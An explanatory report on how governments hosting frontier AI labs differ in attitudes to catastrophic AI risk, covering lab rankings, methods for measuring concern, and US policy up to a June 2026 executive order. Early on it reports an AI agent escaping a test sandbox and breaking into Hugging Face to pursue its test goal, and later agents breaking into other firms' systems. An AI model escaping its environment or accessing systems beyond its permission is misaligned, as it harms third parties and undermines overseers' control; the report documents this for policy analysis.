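# How governments that host frontier AI labs differ in their attitudes to catastrophic AI risk

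## What is being compared, and between which countries?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, the collapse of vital systems, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. Concern centres on general-purpose models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies build the most capable of these models, and most are in the United States or China. Their home governments can inspect, fund or restrict them, while other governments are affected by the models but have little control over their development.

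Governments that host frontier AI labs differ over how likely a catastrophe is, which kind deserves attention and what, if anything, to do about it. Some of the apparent differences are only in wording, because officials in different countries use "risk", "safety" and "control" to mean different things.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse risk is the chance that people use AI to do great harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The system does what its user asks, so the danger comes from the user. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards after pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report is a research review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The tests did not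 show that a novice would succeed. Making a weapon also requires materials, and it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting them still holds people back.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In their account, the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access to do damage. The tendency may arise without malice, because developers specified a goal badly or the model drew the wrong general lesson from its training.

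In a small-scale case in July 2026, an agent running on some of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because the break-in served the goal of the test, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Hugging Face contained the attack, so this was not a full loss of control, but it weakens a reassuring judgement that is now a year old. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control and that the relevant behaviour appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratory settings.

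Some experts consider human extinction from AI plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A government that plays down loss of control may therefore be taking a side in a real dispute among researchers.

Misuse and loss of control overlap. Someone could deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control, and hacking skills are useful to both criminals and escaped AI agents. But precautions against one risk can hinder the response to the other. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work because they did not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify).

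### The harms that most AI policy addresses

Most AI policy deals with harms other than catastrophic risk, such as biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs, illegal content and breaches of privacy. Many of these harms are already happening, and some affect millions of people, but they are smaller in scale than a catastrophe and societies can usually correct them afterwards. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) makes a similar distinction. Its 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included, to concentrate on risks that arise with the most capable systems. It still covers fraud and the labour market, but in separate sections from biological weapons and loss of control.

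Sources use the term "systemic risk" to mean different things. The European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which is close to catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread adoption, such as unemployment.

Because of this difference in subject, the amount of AI regulation in a country is poor evidence of concern about catastrophe. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released a standard that lists 31 risks for AI developers to guard against. The standard is demanding, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. But according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, the list starts with political content, namely violations of "core socialist values".

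### Frontier labs and their host countries

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains such models, rather than one that builds products on models trained by others. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits the number of labs. A host country is one where a frontier lab has its headquarters or main research staff.

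The words "or near" largely determine which countries qualify. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so a strict reading of the term would leave only one host country. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over the same period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Including China is therefore easy to justify, but adding any other country requires a looser reading, and the case for each is different.

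The scores below come from a second measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranks models across a wide range of tests. Tom's Hardware published the American and Chinese scores in late November 2026 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the French score a month earlier in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Artificial Analysis changed its method that autumn, so the French score may not be exactly comparable with the others.

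| Country | Main labs | Distance from the frontier in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | At the frontier. Best public model: Claude Fable 5.2, score 65 |
| China | Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi | Roughly four to nine months behind. Best model: Kimi K3.1 Pro, score 47 |
| Britain | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | At the frontier only if Google's Gemini models count as partly British |
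| France | Mistral | Behind the leading Chinese labs. Best model: Large 4, score 38 |
| Canada | Cohere | Behind Mistral |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, Naver | Behind Mistral |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Behind Mistral |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Behind Mistral |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | Behind Mistral |

The estimates for China vary widely because they measure different things at different times. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind. Its figure for most of 2025 was six to ten months. By November the gap may have begun to widen. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months, possibly widening to nine as Chinese labs lose access to rented American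 chips and American labs make it harder to train on their models' outputs.

Stanford's AI Index, however, put the gap in model performance at only 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). That figure and an estimate in months can both be right, since a few points on a test may represent half a year of work, but politicians can cite whichever suits their argument. In December 2026, Qian noted in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models months behind, while people in Washington kept describing China as catching up. That belief supports the argument that a careless rival leaves no room for caution.

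The gap also varies by task and is large in hacking. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The test measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

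That result compares the models' abilities, not the danger they pose. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to find their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the offensive work, and because it is an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it once people have downloaded it. According to a separate comparison by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged behind the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, so a dangerous ability that appears first in an American model with safeguards may soon be available without them.

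The two leading hosts also differ in how many companies they have to watch. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens of labs in China.

Britain is in the table because of one lab, Google DeepMind, and its claim to be a host has weakened. The lab has its roots in London, but Google's American parent, Alphabet, owns it. In 2026 Google gathered its AI leadership in California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the company's AI research and operations, moved there. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day management to become its chairman and stayed in London, which Google still calls an important hub. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini as American, and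 Artificial Analysis must do so too, since it ranks Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China. Britain is still a host in that many frontier researchers work there, but the people who decide what to train are increasingly elsewhere.

France also has its own AI company, Mistral, though it is further behind. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West. The independent ranking supports a narrower claim, because it does not compare Large 4 with American open models, and at least five Chinese open models scored higher. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the model beats the Chinese ones in some areas, including cyber. Large 4 has the top score, 82%, on one of the three tests in Artificial Analysis's cyber index, but it scored only 16% on another.

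The remaining five countries count as hosts only under a broad definition. Their labs train general-purpose models, and Bengio and colleagues list Cohere's and LG's as examples alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's. None of the five countries' labs was close to the frontier in late 2026. Their governments' attitudes matter less for the risk today than those of the US and Chinese governments, though they may matter more if one of these labs gets closer to the frontier.

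### Whose view counts as the government's?

American officials disagree about AI risk, so phrases such as "Washington believes" can mislead. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations for AI-assisted cyberattacks. The following month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to the launch of Kimi K3 by arguing against slowing AI development with excessive regulation. At about the same time Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the Hugging Face attack by calling for compulsory independent safety tests. Meanwhile CAISI, which is part of the executive branch, was publishing its findings on what attackers could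 do with Kimi K3. State governments, which can pass their own AI laws, add further positions.

China's system leaves less room for public dissent, but it too has several voices. President Xi Jinping spoke about AI risk at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Around the same time, the internet regulator and the state planning commission issued their own documents, and the Communist Party's main theory journal ran an essay on preserving human judgement and power. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, scientists at the state-run Tsinghua University, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, which discusses human extinction as a possible outcome. Their involvement shows that such ideas circulate among respected Chinese experts, but it is weak evidence of what the leadership believes.

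The significance of a statement therefore depends partly on who made it and what power that person or body has to act on it. A leader's speech may set the direction for ministries and companies, while a legislator's warning may lead to no action. A testing institute can know a great deal about a model without having the power to stop its release.

### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually suggests accidents and unintended behaviour, and "AI security" suggests attackers. A translator therefore has to choose between meanings that a Chinese official can leave open, and the choice can make the same document sound like a warning about losing control of AI or a plan for protecting the state.

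Analysts disagree about one such text. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge whose official English version promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought it strongly resembled Western companies' thinking on catastrophic risk. The China Media Project objected that ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to the standard with political content at the top, and concluded that the pledge probably used *anquan* in the Party's sense. The overlap shows that the companies knew the official meaning well, but not that they had only that meaning in mind. Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan thinks the ambiguous term has begun to cover international worries about extreme risks.

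"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is just as ambiguous. Chinese AI policy has used the word for years, and Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A demand for "controllable AI" may have nothing to do with AI systems escaping their operators' control. The word for that is *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", and to Arcesati's knowledge, Xi first applied it specifically to AI in his July speech. Even then, Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worry that a model may pursue goals its developers never intended.

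English-speaking governments have moved from "safety" to "security". The Bletchley Park meeting of 2023 was called the AI Safety Summit. By July 2026, when NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute had "Security" in its name, and neither it nor CAISI still had "Safety". The newer word brings to mind a hacker, a terrorist or a hostile state, so it fits misuse better than loss of control, which may begin without an enemy. A government that adopts the word may have narrowed its concern or only changed the label. The British institute's work suggests that only the label changed, since in 2025 it published results on how well AI models perform the steps needed to copy themselves onto new computers, which is a question about loss of control.

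## How can a government's concern about catastrophic AI risk be measured?

Researchers can't observe a government's concern directly, so they infer it from stated concern and conduct. Stated concern is what a government says about a risk in speeches, documents and declarations. Conduct is what it does about the risk through laws, budgets, testing and enforcement. The two often differ. For example, a president can warn of disaster without funding any response, and a ministry can test models thoroughly without mentioning catastrophe. Opinion polls and ratings of AI companies are separate evidence because they describe citizens and firms.

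### Collecting statements

The simplest method is to collect statements by officials and their advisers. Wasil and Durgin (2024) did this for the two leading hosts in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks), then used the results to find further search terms, such as "existential risk". They selected statements by hand, giving priority to officials, lawmakers, senior academics and staff of frontier labs.

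A comparison of American and Chinese material found people in both countries who worried about AI that escapes human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. US Representative Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. Bingxing Fang, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, warned that AI systems might harm people to protect their own survival. Only the Chinese material dealt with content that might undermine the socialist system. China did not yet have a national AI safety institute, and only the American material described the work of one.

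Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were almost bound to find some in each country. Their search, which they did not intend to be systematic, cannot show how common such views are or how many officials reject them. The speakers also differ. Three of the five American statements come from members of Congress, while four of the seven Chinese statements on safety come from scientists. The other three Chinese statements come from one standard by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Two of those are about illegal or politically forbidden content, so only one official Chinese statement is about severe risk.

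A list can also be one-sided on purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, keeps a running memo of encouraging Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The October version has 13 entries, including President Xi's July speech on loss of control and a September document in which TC260 warned that AI's self-improvement might outrun human control.

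The memo is good evidence against the claim that senior Chinese officials never discuss loss of control in public, because one genuine quotation is enough to refute it, however selective the list. But the memo cannot show how often officials say such things, how they rank the risk against economic growth, or whether anyone acts on the warnings. Some entries are not about catastrophe. For example, the words quoted from Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global governance framework mention no danger. Three entries rely wholly or partly on Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who does not speak for the leadership.

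In July, MIRI introduced Xi's speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. By October it was quoting the speech without that interpretation, which is fairer, since specialists disagree about what Xi meant. The memo is still selective in its use of research. It cites Carnegie's work on China's AI safety institute (CnAISDA) for the names of the institute's leaders, but omits the judgement of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that the government probably backed the institute mainly to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was innovation. However, Carnegie also thought the institute's members might be influencing Xi.

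Chinese researchers make selective comparisons too. In the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) contrasts China's support for "safe and trustworthy AI" with a Western retreat from safety. Yao's evidence includes the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes, although the British one still studied loss of control after the change. Someone who read only the MIRI memo and the Fudan report would conclude that China was the more worried country, while someone who compared Chinese speeches on growth with American senators' warnings would conclude the opposite.

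### Coding policy documents

Researchers can compare different kinds of texts by coding them, which means assigning each relevant passage to a category. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They took government documents from a digital policy database and from a report by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and added white papers and model reports from leading companies. They left out international declarations, local policies, court decisions and think-tank reports because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

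The team read the documents line by line in the original languages and extracted 430 passages. They sorted these using a list of risks and policies adapted from one by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then graded how far the two countries agreed on each:

| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested groups |
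| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions, bias, systems nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, licensing or registration, watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

Catastrophic risk falls under "dangerous capabilities", where the American and Chinese documents agreed more on some risks than on others. Both mentioned biological and chemical weapons. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the concern was how much more a model would help someone build such a weapon than the internet would. A Chinese state-linked research academy included hazardous chemicals in its "content security" tests of models, alongside gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or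 evade oversight, but the American documents discussed these risks far more.

The grades measure how similar the two countries' views are, not how worried they are. Two governments that both thought a risk trivial could still overlap strongly. The study also largely compares the Biden White House with Chinese businesses, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. Two researchers graded each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how consistently its members coded the passages.

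Both studies reflect the situation in 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis in June of that year, and President Trump has since revoked the Biden order. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme for government access to frontier models before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. TC260's September document also came out too late for either study to include. Anyone repeating the work today would need new texts from both countries.

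Researchers also have to reconcile governments' different ways of classifying AI risks. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), one American document lists the qualities of trustworthy AI without prescribing types of risk. A Chinese framework separates risks inherent in AI from risks in its use, and the European Union's code of practice names four systemic risks. Researchers might reasonably disagree about how to fit all three into one scheme.

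### A worked example

Two sentences from 2024, both in Wasil and Durgin's collection, show how much measured concern depends on the coder. Four US senators wrote in a framework on extreme AI risks that hostile states, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors" could misuse very powerful frontier AI to do widespread harm. TC260 wrote in its standard for generative AI that service providers "must treat with caution" any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".

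Suppose a coder gives a document one point for naming a severe risk, one for naming the actor responsible and one for being binding. The rule for awarding each point can be lenient or strict.

| Item | Lenient rule | US | China | Strict rule | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named | Any severe risk | 1 | 1 | Harm on a large scale | 1 | 0 |
| Actor responsible | Anyone named as a cause or as having a duty | 1 | 1 | Someone with a duty to prevent harm | 0 | 1 |
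| Bindingness | A word of obligation | 0 | 1 | An action a regulator could check | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | | 1 | 1 |

Coding the same two sentences gives China a higher score than the United States under the lenient rules and an equal score under the strict ones. If the coder is strict about risk and bindingness but lenient about the actor, the United States scores two points and China scores one.

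The choice of categories matters as much. The American sentence is about misuse, while the Chinese one describes abilities that could lead to loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues put both kinds of risk under "dangerous capabilities", so the two sentences would count as agreement under their scheme. The sentences would have no category in common if misuse and loss of control were coded separately.

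Scoring whole documents would give a different result again, because the senators' framework is entirely about extreme risks, whereas much of the TC260 standard is about forbidden content. But the senators' framework had no binding force, while TC260 writes national standards. The result also depends on which version is scored, since one 2024 version of the TC260 standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons and a later draft removed the reference.

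### Does similar wording mean similar concern?

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, makes the boldest claim based on policy texts. In ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a notice for the report's launch in Geneva, the converging powers include China, the United States and the European Union, along with Brazil, India, South Korea, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The group finds that their policies increasingly address the same four extreme risks:

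- cyberattacks, including attacks on systems that control nuclear weapons
- help with making biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous AI.

According to ICT4Peace, Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) concedes that governments use different terms for these dangers, including "existential", "frontier" and "catastrophic" risks. Treating the terms as equivalent is therefore the report's coding decision. The report also promotes a global compact on extreme AI risks, which is easier to argue for if governments already agree.

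The evidence is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks. Every government has an interest in keeping these capabilities from terrorists, whatever it thinks about the future of AI. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. The evidence is weaker for manipulation. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American companies worried about persuasive AI, while Chinese regulators had long worried about algorithms that could mobilise the public. Both concerns are called manipulation, but protecting voters from propaganda is a different aim from protecting a ruling party from protest. GCSP acknowledges that loss of control is the most debated of the four risks and the hardest to define.

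The evidence also comes from bodies with very different powers. GCSP's examples for the United States include laws in California and New York, a draft bill in Congress and the voluntary federal scheme. Its examples for the UAE include the rules of one company, G42, and its examples for China include a framework from a Shanghai laboratory as well as TC260's standards. Some legal facts are also uncertain. GCSP says Brazil has passed a law, while the Strategic Foresight Group says it is still developing one.

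Several of these texts also share a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special rules apply to a model. GCSP puts it at around 10^26 operations in South Korea's and China's rules, and reports that the draft bill in Congress aims for a comparable level. This technical agreement about which models deserve attention would make a treaty easier to write, but the same threshold can trigger a compulsory test in one country and a voluntary notice in another.

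Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* gives a nearly opposite account of the same summer, emphasizing China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. The two accounts are compatible because governments can list the same dangers and still disagree about who should make the rules.

### Country indices

An index combines many indicators into one score per country, and the score depends on which indicators its makers choose. Some AI indices emphasise innovation and investment, while others assess ethics, governance or skills (World Economic Forum, *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*, 2025).

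The *Global Index for AI Safety* comes closest to measuring concern about catastrophe. Yi Zeng's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published it in February 2025. It rates 40 countries in six areas: cybersecurity and AI incidents; national safety institutes; laws and policies; research papers and patents; international participation; and preparation for existential risks. Government planning makes up 60% of the existential-risk score, and an outside body's grades for AI companies make up the rest. The team found no government plan for existential risk in any country. Government planning is the indicator closest to government concern about catastrophe, but every country scores the same on it, so the differences in the ranking come from the other indicators.

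In July 2025 many of the same researchers published a broader ranking, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It uses 43 indicators of AI development, the conditions for governing it, the policies in place and their effects. China ranked first and the United States second, the reverse of the previous year, and the researchers explained the American fall mainly by the repeal of Biden's executive order. The index can therefore reflect a change in policy, but countries also score higher for public acceptance of AI and a strong AI industry, neither of which shows concern about catastrophic risk. The Chinese state and the city of Beijing funded the work.

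A third Chinese ranking, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), came out in July 2026. The centre is at Fudan University, and the central and Shanghai governments back it, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The index weights capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability equally and divides them into 37 indicators.

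None of the 37 indicators used by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance measures catastrophic risk. The closest are the number of AI incidents, the development of governance tools and the maturity of government oversight, which together make up one-eighth of the total score. Some indicators reward a lack of concern. Countries get points for public trust in AI, so public worry lowers their score. They also get points for supplying open-weight models, which nobody can recall if they prove dangerous.

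The scores of six host countries in two of the Chinese indices show how much the choice of indicators matters:

| Country | Global Index for AI Safety, 2025 | Global AI Governance Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 74.6 | 52.1 |
| China | 72.7 | 71.4 |
| Japan | 66.6 | 45.2 |
| Canada | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| France | 54.5 | 57.6 |

Britain is 1.4 points behind the United States in one index and more than 25 points behind in the other. The gaps differ because the indices measure different things, not because British concern changed. Countries score higher on the first for having a safety institute and signing international statements, and on the second for having supercomputers, patents and renewable energy.

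Two of the three Chinese rankings put the United States first, so those two don't simply favor China. National preferences show more in the choice of what to measure. The Fudan researchers write that their framework closely matches China's own ideas about governing AI. They also made inclusiveness a quarter of the score, and China came first in that category with 75.1 points, against 60.4 for the United States.

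A government that cared only about catastrophic risk would probably score badly on the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). The index gives equal weight to five dimensions, draws on evidence of government policy, civil society activity and supporting conditions, and deducts points for AI systems that it classes as an unacceptable risk. Its makers complain that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harm to people, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

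### Recording conduct

A government's actions are usually better evidence of its concern than its statements, because it risks more by acting. It makes powerful enemies if it passes a law that delays a leading company's next model, but it risks almost nothing by giving a speech. Researchers still have to decide which actions to count and how much weight to give each one.

One way is to score a country's AI safety bodies and AI laws, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) does. A country gets ten points for a founding AI safety institute, eight for an established body, five for an announced one and two for a proposed one. A general AI law earns ten points when fully enforced, eight when partly enforced, six once adopted and four while pending. The scale sensibly separates promises from working rules. But it gives points for legislation only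 to general AI laws, and bases them on how far each law has advanced, not on what it requires, so a fully enforced general law that never mentioned catastrophe would earn all ten.

Counting policy frameworks can mislead because it treats binding and non-binding ones alike. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, 78% of the policy frameworks recorded in the Global South are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Counting only binding rules can also mislead, because companies sometimes follow voluntary schemes and governments sometimes leave laws unenforced.

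Counting national safety institutions can overstate how much capacity governments have to test AI models. The Global Index for AI Safety includes an Argentine unit that Argentina's government presented as a tool against cybercrime. It also includes a French evaluation centre that was at first only an agreement between two public bodies to set up a programme. It would be more useful to know whether an institute can examine models before release, how many specialists it employs and whether anyone can delay a release because of its findings.

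Spending on AI safety would be a good measure if budgets were comparable. In 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund outside research in at least the same proportion. Checking a government against that target requires deciding what counts as safety research. A Chinese budget for *anquan* might pay for censorship tools, and an American budget for "AI security" might pay for protecting trade secrets.

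Governments may also act for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, as Carnegie's explanation for China's safety institute suggests. Inaction does not necessarily show a lack of concern either. A small country may have no frontier model to test, and an American president who wants a binding law still needs Congress to pass it. Actions reveal most about a government's concern when they go against its other interests, such as holding back a model that its own industry or armed forces want.

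## How seriously does the United States government take catastrophic AI risk?

The United States government treats AI-assisted hacking and weapons-making as threats to national security, but it relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. President Trump opposes rules that might slow the industry. His administration paid little attention to loss of control until autumn 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Three states have passed binding laws on catastrophic risk, and members of Congress from both parties want similar federal laws.

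### The Biden order and its repeal

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it without asking Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations of compute, and to hand over their safety test results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

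The order targeted models that could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. But it gave the government no power to block a model, however bad its test results were.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, so revoking it does not by itself prove that he dismissed catastrophic risk. But his administration did not replace the reporting rules for more than 16 months, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

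### A new name for the testing institute

The Biden administration had announced a US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in the same week as the order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

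CAISI kept the job of testing models under voluntary agreements. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and to oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies. The joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026 fits this role.

Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also makes that risk harder to include, because a tester can show that a model writes working attack code but would find it much harder to show in advance that a model would escape its operators' control. So the change was more than a new label, even though much of the testing continued.

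### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan has more than 90 policy actions, and one of its main aims is to remove regulations that hold back American AI, according to Edwards (2026), in *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*. It also has several passages on severe risks:

- **Frontier models:** The most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. CAISI is to test for these risks together with the developers.
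- **Biology:** Institutions that receive federal research money must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers.
- **Cyber:** The Department of Homeland Security is to set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about AI-related threats.
- **Control:** The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is to run a programme on understanding how models work and keeping them under control.

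In the biology passage, the administration called for enforcement rather than reliance on voluntary assurances. It was therefore willing to support a binding rule against a catastrophic risk when the rule applied to laboratories and DNA suppliers, but it proposed nothing similar for AI developers. The passage on control is early evidence of interest in the subject, but the administration gave a practical reason for it: unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, despite their risks.

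Over the same period, the administration and its allies tried to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee revised a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to make compliance a condition of receiving certain federal broadband funds, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium the following month. In December Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to withhold broadband money from states with conflicting laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws, but Congress has not done so, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

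### Mythos and the dispute over a new order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much greater hacking ability than earlier ones. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change in the Washington debate after the announcement, most visibly among senior Trump officials. For months they had dismissed national security concerns about AI, and their main work on AI had been trying to override state safety laws.

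Mythos probably had this effect because it met the administration's own test. Officials who doubted predictions about future AI could see a dangerous ability in an existing model. Agencies responsible for cybersecurity also already had the staff, budgets and authority to respond. Officials could take the danger seriously without accepting that AI might escape human control.

Officials still disagreed for months over whether to prioritize protecting the country from faster cyberattacks or avoiding a burden on the industry, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and other technology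 leaders.

The May draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the order that Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. That description is fair, but the industry obtained a much shorter review than the one first proposed.

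### How the June order works

The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
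3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can improve their defences early.

Under the text, the 30 days end when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, which may happen some time before the public can use it. Press reports often describe the period as a review before public release.

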